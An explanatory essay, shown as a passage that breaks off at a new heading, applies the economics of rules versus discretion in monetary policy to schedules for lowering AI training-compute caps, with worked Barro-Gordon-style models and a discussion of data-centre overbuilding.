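# Rules versus discretion in monetary policy, applied to AI compute caps

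## What do monetary policy and AI compute caps have in common?

Monetary policy is a central bank's control of interest rates and the money supply. Since the 1930s, economists have argued over whether a central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve, should follow a rule fixed in advance or use its judgement at each decision. Regulating AI raises a similar choice. Several proposals would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Training methods keep improving, so the cap has to fall over time to remain effective. It could follow a timetable set at the start, or experts could periodically decide how to lower it.

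### What a central bank decides

A modern central bank mainly steers a short-term interest rate, roughly the rate at which commercial banks lend to one another overnight. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly. A lower rate has the opposite effects and usually raises employment for a while. The bank uses the rate it controls to influence inflation, which it can't control directly. Inflation often takes a year or more to respond, and never does so exactly as planned.

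A rule is a policy fixed in advance. It can be a set path, like Milton Friedman's proposal that the money supply grow by the same percentage every year whatever the economy is doing. It can also be a formula that responds to data, such as "raise the interest rate by one and a half points for each point that inflation rises". The formula is still a rule because anyone with the data can work out what the central bank will do. Discretion is the freedom to choose the best policy afresh at each decision. A rule can be lax, for example by prescribing high inflation, and a central bank with full discretion can be strict.

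Discretion lets a central bank do what a rule would have prescribed and depart from it when the rule gives a bad answer. Its drawback is that other people act on what they expect the bank to do. Unions sign wage contracts for a year or more, and lenders fix mortgage rates for decades. Once they have signed, the bank faces a different choice from the one it faced when it announced its plans. A plan is time inconsistent if it is best when the bank announces it but stops being best once others have acted on it. A commitment is an arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible to depart from the plan, and credibility is the degree to which others expect the bank to carry the plan out. Commitment also has a drawback, because nobody can write a rule that foresees everything; a formula drafted in 2006 would have contained nothing about the banking collapse of 2008.

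### Training compute, thresholds and caps

Developers build a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. These operations are usually counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) costs around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to finish it.

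Regulators are interested in training compute because it is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which they cannot measure in time. More compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, but it improves practical abilities less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites early versions of GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting FLOP because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then the limit may come too late. A central bank does much the same when it sets an interest rate because it cannot set inflation directly.

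A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which legal duties begin. A compute cap is an amount above which training is forbidden. Governments have so far enacted thresholds, but caps appear only in draft treaties.

The European Union's AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a good deal of discretion. Under Article 51, as the AI Act Service Desk presents it, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the threshold through delegated acts, which are regulations it issues under powers the law already grants. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can also classify a model below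 the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As the National Law Review explains, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation who counts as a developer. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and kept the decision for themselves.

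The best-known draft cap is lower than both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's model treaty in full. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models already public in 2025 would have exceeded the cap. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's figures.

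The thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 differ in their legal consequences as well as their size. A company that crosses the European or Californian threshold has to complete paperwork and tests but may continue training, whereas crossing the threshold in the MIRI draft would violate the treaty. Definitions of training compute also differ somewhat. Most estimates count only the final main run, while the EU adds later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

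### Why a constant cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Set it to 1 in the year the cap takes effect. What the cap really permits, measured in that year's terms, is then

**effective cap = cap × efficiency**

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples each year, a round figure close to the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. After two years, efficiency is nine times its starting level, so a developer who obeys the cap can train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The effective cap has risen without anyone voting to relax it. After a little over four years, the factor passes 100, and the same legal cap permits what 10^26 FLOP would have permitted at the start. To keep the effective cap constant, regulators would have to cut the legal cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and,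 soon after the fourth year, to below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring only begins under MIRI's draft.

If a central bank holds its interest rate at 3% while inflation climbs from 1% to 4%, its policy has loosened, because the borrowing cost after inflation has fallen from 2% to -1%. Economists call the stated rate the nominal rate and the rate after inflation the real rate. The same distinction applies to compute. The legal cap in FLOP is the nominal figure, and the real figure is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year.

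The drift is already visible in a threshold written into law. California uses 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than that to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The threshold therefore misses some frontier models. One forum commenter, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply fairly pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, but the threshold would still be a poor definition of the frontier.

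A second way to hold the product steady is to stop efficiency from growing. Scher and colleagues propose a draft that restricts research into better training algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If the research restriction worked perfectly, the cap could stay where it is. They don't assume it will, and the draft allows the threshold to change.

By contrast, regulators face pressure to raise thresholds that trigger duties, because more models cross any given line as companies spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's line by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A regulator has to raise the compute figure as the frontier advances to inspect only the few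 most advanced models, but lower it to keep everybody below a fixed level of capability. The EU could use its amendment power to do either.

### Who would lower the ceiling

The idea of a falling compute cap goes back at least to March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote an article for TIME. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which he thought was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a limit on training compute that governments would "move downward over the coming years" as algorithms improved. He described the falling limit in a single sentence, without specifying a rate of decline or who would set it.

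Two methods could fill that gap. A preset decline schedule lowers the cap by amounts fixed in advance. For example, a treaty might divide the cap by three every January. Under expert review, a body of specialists meets periodically to decide where the cap should be. In monetary policy terms, the schedule is a rule and the review is discretion. An indexed cap, which a formula adjusts as measured efficiency changes, would also be a rule, but one that responds to data.

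Most of the treaty texts drafted so far provide for the cap to be reviewed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts the cap at 10^24 FLOP and has diplomats from the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider it. Miotti recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but prescribes no rate at which the cap should fall. An international agency of experts, which the parties would still have to negotiate, would later take over adjusting the cap, and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Scher and colleagues instead have a technical body propose changes from the outset, subject to a veto by the leading governments.

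A less closely related proposal applies discretionary policy to a different instrument. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that the American government require AI companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on serving customers (perhaps 70%) and on published safety research (perhaps 25%). The government would then adjust those shares as it measured what the models could do.

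Neither treaty draft contains a dated schedule of reductions, so any argument about whether a schedule would do better has to come from elsewhere. The general form of that argument has received the most attention in monetary economics.

### The comparison so far

Very few people have compared monetary policy with AI compute caps. The closest comparison is an internet forum post that proposes a "global central bank for AI". Its author thinks the present pace of AI progress is largely fine but worries that growth is exponential, and wants to make it linear before it becomes too fast to handle. The bank would aim to have AI automate an additional 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. At 0.6 points a year, AI's share would rise from 2% to 50% in eighty years. The author prefers an economic target to scores on AI tests because it is harder to game and because everybody understands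 unemployment. The author describes the scheme as a draft and leaves how the bank would enforce the target to further research, with limits on hardware as one possibility.

This resembles an inflation target, a published number that a central bank pursues with whatever tools it has. The post borrows the institution from central banking but omits the theory about promises and expectations, which is the part relevant to a falling cap.

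Other uses of the vocabulary are less closely related. In *Establish 'AI Central Bank' to align value with risk at work* (Tilo, 2026), the "AI Central Bank" is a scheme for governing AI inside a company. *The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), comes closer to the institutional question. It argues for an American agency, preferably with several members and independent of the president, and cites the Federal Reserve as an exception to the Supreme Court's recent hostility to independent agencies. That point concerns constitutional law and doesn't settle what rule, if any, the agency should follow.

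The pairings in the table are therefore inferences from the definitions, and some are looser than others. The pairing of inflation with capability is one of the looser ones, because inflation is a published statistic and there is no agreed measure of capability.

| Monetary policy | Compute caps |
|---|---|
| Central bank | Agency or panel that sets the cap |
| Interest rate or money growth, which the bank controls | Legal cap in FLOP |
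| Inflation, which the bank can only influence | Capability of the strongest model that anyone may train |
| Nominal and real interest rate | Training compute and effective compute |
| Fixed path, such as constant money growth | Preset decline schedule |
| Formula that responds to inflation | Indexed cap |
| Discretion at each meeting | Expert review |
| Time inconsistency: reason to allow more inflation once wages are fixed | Possible reason to put off a promised cut once developers have acted on it |
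| Commitment, such as a law that binds the bank to low inflation | Treaty terms that make a promised cut hard to cancel |
| Credibility with workers, firms and lenders | Credibility with AI developers and rival governments |
| Economic shock that the rule did not foresee | Sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency |

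## Why would a central bank break a promise it meant to keep?

Economists first argued for monetary rules mostly because they doubted the officials in charge. About forty years passed before anyone showed that a rule could help even a competent and honest central bank.

### Doubts about the officials

Simons (1936), in *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy*, objected that businesses cannot plan if they must keep guessing what the monetary authorities will do next. He wanted the legislature to set the rules and leave private people to act within them. Dellas and Tavlas, in *Milton Friedman and the Case for Flexible Exchange Rates and Monetary Rules*, quote him calling a managed currency without legislated rules "one of the most dangerous forms of 'planning.'" Simons and his colleagues at the University of Chicago compared several possible rules on criteria that included simplicity and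 how far a rule would reduce political pressure, according to *A Reconsideration of the Doctrinal Foundations of Monetary Policy Rules* (2021).

Milton Friedman doubted that officials knew enough to stabilize the economy. Monetary policy works with a long delay, so a stimulus meant for a recession can arrive during the recovery. In 1953 Friedman showed that if the effects of policy vary as much as the disturbances they are supposed to cancel, the correlation between the two has to be below -0.5 before policy steadies the economy at all. With a weaker negative correlation, an active central bank makes the economy less stable than a passive one would, even though it pushes in the right direction more often than not. "We simply do not know enough", he wrote in 1968, in a passage that *Rethinking Central Banking* quotes, and this ignorance was his main reason for proposing constant money growth.

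In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) assumed that officials pursue their private interests just as business people do. He didn't blame them for it, but he wanted a structure in which their self-interest would also serve the public.

These arguments are serious, but they weaken as forecasts improve and governments appoint better people. They also have a logical gap, which Fischer describes in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. A central bank with discretion can always choose to follow a good rule. Until 1977, discretion therefore seemed at least as good as any rule, provided capable people exercised it.

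### What Kydland and Prescott added

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) set aside both of Friedman's doubts by assuming that policymakers know the size and timing of their policies' effects and that everyone agrees on what society wants. They showed that even then, choosing the best policy afresh at each decision generally gives a worse result than following a suitable rule.

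A central bank can end up breaking a promise it meant to keep because workers, firms and investors act on what they expect the government to do. An engineer steering a rocket doesn't have this problem and can recalculate the best course at every moment, because the rocket doesn't react to what the engineer might do later.

The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but that once houses exist it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government might announce that it will never build the dams, and people would stay away if they believed it. But they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, even a government that cares only about the public good will want to protect them. So they build houses, and the government then builds the dams. Its announcement was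 sincere and its goals never changed, but the new houses made the dams worth building.

Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to cancel its patent and let everyone use it. Hardly anyone recommends deciding case by case whether to honor patents, since inventors would soon stop relying on them.

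Kydland and Prescott make the general argument with two periods. In the first, people make a decision based partly on the policy they expect in the second. The best plan counts every effect of second-period policy, including its effect on that first decision. But by the second period the decision has already been made, so a policymaker with discretion ignores that effect. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if expected policy did not influence the first decision, or if the influence did not matter to anyone.

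Policymakers may weigh the whole future correctly at every step and still break the promise. The trouble, as Kydland and Prescott put it, is "not that they are stupid or evil". Nor does the problem depend on conflict within society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even when all households are identical, which made it surprising.

They also simulated a government that adjusts a tax credit for business investment. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government calculates its best policy from the estimates, firms adapt, and the economists have to estimate again. Under one set of assumptions, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but its performance deteriorated after the third and ended up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. Under another, the economy's swings grew with every round.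 Because the simulations depend on numbers the authors picked, they show that continual adjustment can backfire but provide little evidence of how often it does.

Kydland and Prescott rejected the argument that discretion can always imitate a rule, because an imitation that the bank may drop at any time doesn't shape people's expectations in the same way. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. By then, most of the people affected would have made their decisions knowing the new rule, and the government would have little chance to surprise them.

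### The temptation in numbers

Kydland and Prescott applied their argument to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed the case into what became the standard model. A simple version needs only two equations. The first describes the economy:

**y = yₙ + b(π − πᵉ)**

Here y is output, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they signed their wage contracts. The natural level of output, yₙ, is where output settles when people have forecast inflation correctly. If prices rise faster than people expected, wages lag behind, so labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. The number b is the extra output from each point of surprise inflation.

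The second equation gives the loss that the central bank wants to keep as small as possible:

**L = ½π² + ½λ(y − yₙ − k)²**

The bank dislikes inflation, and it dislikes missing its target for output, which lies k above the natural level. The weight it puts on output is λ. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, point out that taxes and unemployment benefits can lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole, so the public too may want output above its natural level. Surprise inflation also shrinks government debts, which gives governments another reason to like it. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation cut the real value of its debt by about $10 billion, roughly as much as the Federal Reserve raised from creating money in a year.

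Now suppose the bank has discretion. By the time it acts, workers have signed their contracts and πᵉ is just a number it has to accept. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

**L = ½π² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²**

To find the inflation rate with the smallest loss, differentiate with respect to π and set the result to zero:

**π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0**, so **π = λb(bπᵉ + k) / (1 + λb²)**

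For illustration, let b = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, with everything in percentage points. The bank's best choice is then (πᵉ + 4)/3. If people expect no inflation, it will create 1.33%. But people can do this calculation too. If they expect 1.33%, the bank will choose 1.78%, and if they expect 1.78% it will choose 1.93%. Their forecast comes true only at 2%, where the bank no longer gains from a surprise. Setting π equal to πᵉ in the general formula gives the same answer directly:

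**π = λbk** = 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2

Output is still at its natural level because nobody has misjudged inflation. Inflation adds ½ × 2² = 2 to the loss, and the missed output target adds ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4, for a total of 6.

If a bank can commit itself, people expect whatever inflation rate it commits to, so π always equals πᵉ and output stays at its natural level. The bank can't reduce the 4 points of loss from output, but it can avoid adding to them by committing to zero inflation, which leaves its total loss at 4.

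| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank chooses | Output relative to natural level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, keeping its commitment | 0 | 4 |
| 2% | 2%, under discretion | 0 | 6 |
| 0% | 1.33%, cheating once while people trust it | +1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2% | 0%, keeping a promise that nobody believed | −2 | 9 |

A bank with discretion can't achieve a loss of 4, because that requires people to expect zero inflation. If they did, the bank could reduce its loss to 2.67 by creating a little inflation, which would be an improvement by society's own standards, with more people in work. Everyone knows this before signing a contract, so nobody expects zero inflation, and the bank ends up with a loss of 6 instead of the 4 it could have had if it were unable to cheat.

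Even a central banker who announces zero inflation in good faith can then create 2%, because once people expect 2%, breaking the promise hurts the public less than keeping it. If the bank delivers zero anyway, wages have risen by more than prices, firms cut jobs, and output falls two points below its natural level. The loss is then 9, which is more than the loss from going along with 2%.

Inflation under discretion is λbk, so it is higher if the bank cares more about output (λ), if surprises have a larger effect (b), or if the output target is more ambitious (k). None of these raises output on average. Doubling k to 8 would double inflation to 4% and leave output unchanged.

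### When reputation can replace a rule

So far the bank has acted as if what it does this year doesn't affect what people believe next year. Real central banks make decisions repeatedly, and they lose trust when they break a promise. Barro and Gordon (1983) ask whether the prospect of losing trust is enough to make a bank keep its promises without a law requiring it to.

Barro and Gordon suppose that people believe the bank's announcement as long as the bank met their expectations in the previous period. If it breaks its promise, people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period, then trust it again. The bank weighs the gain from cheating now, which Barro and Gordon call the temptation, against the loss from a period without trust.

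With the numbers above, the temptation is 4 − 2.67 = 1.33. A period without trust is worse than one with it by 6 − 4 = 2, but it comes later, so the bank gives it less weight. The promise of zero inflation holds if the bank weighs the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If a period lasts one year, any discount rate up to 50% meets this condition. But a period lasts as long as people take to react, and if wage contracts run for three years, a bank that discounts the future by 15% a year already falls slightly short.

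A less patient bank can still do better than discretion. Suppose it gives the next period a weight of only 0.4. A promise of zero inflation is then not credible, because the temptation to break it, 1.33, exceeds the discounted penalty of 0.8. A promise of 0.5% is just credible. People already expect some inflation, so the gain from a further surprise falls to 0.75, and the discounted penalty also falls to 0.75. The loss is 4.125, compared with 6 under discretion.

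In Barro and Gordon's own model, a promise of zero inflation cannot be enforced. Each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit as the one before, so the temptation to break the promise is exactly as large as the penalty before discounting. Since the penalty comes later, it is always too small. They note that a different loss function could make the ideal rule enforceable, as it does here. More generally, they find that reputation leads to an outcome between the ideal rule and discretion, and closer to discretion the less the bank cares about the future.

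Reputation can keep a central bank to its promise only under several conditions, some of them fragile. One is that trust takes time to recover. If a bank could restore its reputation immediately, it would have nothing to lose by breaking its promise, and people would expect it to do so every time.

In this model, reputation can make the bank keep its promise only if there is also no known final period. In the last period, the bank has no future trust to protect, so it will cheat and people will expect it to. It therefore has no trust to protect in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so reputation doesn't restrain the bank even at the start.

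People must also be able to tell whether the bank has cheated, but inflation depends partly on events the bank doesn't control, such as a jump in the price of oil. Barro and Gordon suggest that people might withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some critical level. An honest bank would then sometimes lose its reputation through bad luck. Long punishments do no harm as long as they remain a threat, but they would do harm when bad luck triggered them.

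A central bank is more tempted to break its promise in an emergency such as a war, when the government badly needs revenue and discounts the future heavily. A rule can allow for this if everyone can observe the emergency. Under Barro and Gordon's version, inflation rises above expectations when a surprise is especially valuable and falls below them in quieter times, so that people expect no surprise on average. The bank has to accept some recessions in return for its freedom in emergencies, which is hard because each recession will look pointless at the time.

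Perhaps the most awkward problem is that the theory doesn't determine how long people withhold their trust. One period, five periods and forever each support a different outcome, and Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to choose among them. Clarida, Galí and Gertler leave reputation out of their main analysis in *The Science of Monetary Policy* (1999), and cite the economist Kenneth Rogoff's view that equilibria that depend on reputation are too fragile to be satisfactory. Reputation can therefore partly substitute for a rule, but relying on it would be risky where the decisions are few, the end date is known or outsiders can't check what the authority did.

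### Do central bankers want too much output?

The bank's incentive to break its promise depends on k. If the bank aims for the natural level of output, k is zero and the incentive disappears, so inflation, given by the formula λbk, is zero even under full discretion.

Some economists who know central banks well think they normally resist the temptation to break their promises. Blinder wrote *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* as both an academic and a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. According to Clarida and colleagues, his view is that nobody at the Board was pressing for output above its natural level, and that American policymakers behaved as if someone had instructed them not to. The economist Bennett McCallum argues that any rational central bank will see that it loses more in the long run by misleading the public than it gains.

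McCallum's argument is a version of the argument from reputation, so it holds only under the same conditions. Blinder's is harder to answer because he denies that the temptation exists. His evidence comes from inside the institution, but it dates from the 1990s, after central bankers had learned to fear inflation from a painful decade of it. It is less informative about the officials who let inflation rise in the late 1960s and 1970s.

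The historical record is ambiguous as well. The theory became popular largely because it offered an explanation for persistently high inflation from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. But inflation then fell across the rich countries, and Benjamin Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner objected that most of them had made no obvious institutional change of the kind the theory calls for. A possible reply is that several governments had appointed central bank heads who disliked inflation more than the public did. Still, the theory explains the rise in inflation better than the fall, which limits how much confidence we can have in it as history.

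### The cost of discretion without that aim

Clarida and colleagues show that discretion worsens outcomes even if Blinder is right. Economists call this problem stabilisation bias. It arises because a firm that will keep its price for a while takes into account the costs and demand it expects later, so inflation today depends partly on what people expect the bank to do.

Suppose inflation equals half the output gap (the distance of output from its natural level), plus the inflation people expect next period, plus a cost shock such as a rise in energy prices. The shock adds one percentage point to inflation at first and halves each period. The bank wants both inflation and the output gap at zero, so it has no wish to push output above its natural level. As before, it gives output half the weight of inflation.

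Under discretion, the bank takes expectations as given. Lowering output by 1 point then reduces inflation by half a point, and the bank's best choice is to let inflation rise and output fall by 1 point each. Both return to zero as the shock fades.

If a bank can commit itself to holding output down in proportion to the shock for as long as the shock lasts, firms expect lower inflation in later periods and raise their prices less now. Each point of lost output then lowers inflation by a full point, twice as much as without the commitment. The bank therefore fights inflation harder, so output falls by 1.33 points and inflation rises by only 0.67. The total loss over the life of the shock is 0.89 instead of 1, an improvement of 11%. This is much smaller than the gap between 6 and 4 in the earlier example, though it would grow if the shock lasted longer.

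The promise is still time inconsistent. In the second period, the plan requires output to be 0.67 points below its natural level. By then the promise has already restrained prices in the first period, and a bank that people still trusted would prefer a gap of only 0.44 points. It would like to be lenient now and promise to be tough later, and it would like to do the same in the next period. Firms anticipate this, so unless something binds the bank, they never expect the tough policy, and the shock causes more inflation from the start.

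The best possible commitment also makes policy depend on the past. Under discretion, the bank lets output recover as inflation falls, but under this commitment it keeps reducing output as long as inflation remains above target. Someone who looked only at current conditions would see no reason to do this. Clarida and colleagues find that appointing a central banker who especially dislikes inflation can reproduce the simpler promise in the example, but apparently not this one. They also warn that the interest rate formula behind the best commitment could allow swings in output and inflation that happen only because people expect them. They observed in 1999 that no major central bank made either kind of binding commitment about its future policy.

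## Would a body that reviews compute caps face the same temptation?

In monetary policy, workers and lenders sign contracts before the central bank acts. With a compute cap, AI companies move first, when they decide how many data centres to build. They have to spend the money before they know where the cap will be when the data centres open.

Suppose governments agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP and announce that reviewers will lower it as training methods improve. A company still has a reason to buy more chips than it expects the cap to let it use, because if the reviewers ever raise the cap, it can train a stronger model months before a rival without those chips. Once the chips are in place, a higher cap would allow better models with little further investment, while the promised cut would leave expensive chips without the work they were bought for. Reviewers who dislike waste as well as danger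 will therefore set the cap somewhat higher than they had planned. Companies can predict this, so they build for the higher cap.

This is Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example again, with data centres in place of houses. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes part of the same sequence. Developers confident that a limit would expire could spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and governments might then have to amend the agreement to cover those preparations. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months, and a planned build time of 12 months for the quickest gigawatt-scale one. If reviewers meet once a year, a company could build an entire site between meetings.

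Economists have estimated the size of this effect for flood plains, though apparently not for data centres. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) uses decades of American census data from areas that gained levees under the Flood Control Act of 1936 to simulate two kinds of policymaker. A policymaker who can commit builds levees and then lets them gradually decay, because a promise of upkeep would draw more people in. A policymaker who can't commit builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move into the flood plain. The ratio applies to houses rather than chips, but it suggests that the effect can be large even when the policymaker cares only about public welfare.

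### A model of overbuilding

The following illustration adapts the Barro-Gordon model to AI compute caps. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't come from any published study of caps.

All quantities are in log10 FLOP, so 24 means 10^24 FLOP and each step of one means ten times as much. The safe cap, s, is the one the reviewers would choose before anyone had built anything, having weighed the benefits of stronger models against the dangers. The cap they actually set is c, and k is the largest training run that companies have the capacity to complete. Companies build m above the cap they expect, cᵉ:

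**k = cᵉ + m**

The reviewers try to keep this loss as small as possible:

**L = ½A(c − s)² + ½B(k − c)²**

A is the weight they put on safety, and B is the weight they put on capacity that the cap leaves idle. Under discretion, the reviewers take k as given, because the data centres already exist. Differentiating with respect to c and setting the result to zero gives

**A(c − s) − B(k − c) = 0**, so **c = (As + Bk) / (A + B)**

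Let s = 24, m = 1, A = 2 and B = 1. If companies expect a cap of 24, they build 25, and the reviewers then choose 24.33. If companies expect 24.33, they build 25.33 and the reviewers choose 24.44. The forecast comes true only when c equals cᵉ. At that point k − c is simply m, and the formula becomes

**c = s + (B/A)m** = 24 + ½ × 1 = 24.5

The reviewers therefore end up with a cap of 10^24.5 FLOP, about 3.2 times too high by their own standards. If they could commit to a cap, they would set it at 10^24 FLOP.

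| Cap that companies expect | Capacity they build | Cap the reviewers set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 24, keeping their commitment | 0.50 |
| 24.5 | 25.5 | 24.5, under discretion | 0.75 |
| 24 | 25 | 24.33, relaxing once while companies trust them | 0.33 |
| 24.5 | 25.5 | 24, keeping a promise that nobody believed | 1.13 |

Companies respond to a higher cap by building more, so the extra leniency doesn't put a larger share of the capacity to use. Whether or not the reviewers commit, companies can complete a run ten times larger than the cap allows.

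The problem disappears if B is zero, because the reviewers then ignore idle capacity and set the cap at s whatever companies build. It also disappears if m is zero, because there is then no idle capacity to consider. Otherwise, the size of the error depends on the ratio of the weights. Reviewers who put twenty times as much weight on safety as on idle capacity would set the cap at 24.05, only about 12% too high.

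A falling cap makes it hard to keep m at zero. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the cap has to fall by 0.48 a year on this scale. A company whose data centre exactly matched last year's cap then has three times the capacity this year's cap allows, even though it never speculated on a looser cap. If companies kept what they had, m would be 0.48, and reviewers with the weights in the example would set the cap 1.7 times too high. The error of 0.5 in the main example amounts to a cap always about a year behind schedule.

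Governments could try to reduce m directly. Kydland and Prescott note that houses go up on the flood plain "in the absence of a law prohibiting" them, and the equivalent here would be a limit on building data centres. *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010) supports the general idea of using a second instrument. It finds that a government's promises about future climate policy stop being time inconsistent if it can subsidise research optimally today. But a limit on construction would be a blunt tool. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof objects that a moratorium on data centres would hit everyday AI use as hard as training new models.

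### The money at stake

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. The count includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a figure for money already spent and projected that companies would add $745 billion in 2026.

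Anthropic, which trains frontier models itself, has obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. At about a million dollars for a run of 10^24 FLOP, one year's payments would cover some 70,000 runs at the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. (Anthropic rents computing from some of the technology companies in Bloomberg's count, so adding the two totals would count some spending twice.)

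Only part of this money is sunk, meaning that no later decision can recover it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) classes $213.8 billion of Anthropic's obligations, or about 24%, as conditional or terminable. A lease on an unbuilt data centre may oblige the company to pay regardless of the cap, which gives the company a reason to ask for a higher one. But the steel, power and chips could still be used elsewhere, so reviewers who care about society as a whole have little reason to agree until the data centre is built, when they too would be tempted to raise the cap.

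Reviewers would already face much of the same temptation with the frontier companies. Suppose a cap of 10^24 took effect when these companies could already complete runs of 10^26. Reviewers with the weights in the example would want to set the cap at 10^24.67, or 4.6 times too high, at their first meeting.

### Would the capacity really be idle?

A company under a training cap can still use its chips to serve customers, so they might not sit idle. In a securities filing quoted in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit them. Gan models both extremes, in which all of the compute switches to customers immediately or none does,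 and doesn't try to settle how much could switch.

The accounts give a rough idea of how much compute would have to switch to other uses. Gan calculates that at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers, including research, free users and internal use. But a cap on the size of training runs would directly affect only a small part of this. felipecalerof puts final training runs at about a tenth of the compute that companies use for research and development, based mainly on an estimate for one laboratory in one year. If that holds for Anthropic, the cap might displace around 7% of its compute. A very low cap would displace more, because it would also rule out the larger experiments. Safety research could use some of the displaced compute.

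Chips would probably stay busy as long as customers want more computing than companies can supply. Reviewers would still feel some pressure, because investors paid for the chips expecting stronger models that would earn more. "Idle capacity" in the model is therefore best understood as capacity worth less than its owners planned. B is smaller than it would be if whole data centres had to shut, but still above zero.

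The pressure may also grow. An overhang is the gap between what a cap permits and what the available chips and algorithms could achieve. felipecalerof argues that it widens for as long as the cap holds, which makes breaking the cap cheaper and more rewarding. This could happen more slowly if a long-lasting cap reduced demand for chips and so discouraged hardware improvements, or if a general shortage of computing left less of it unused.

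### Other reasons for changing a cap

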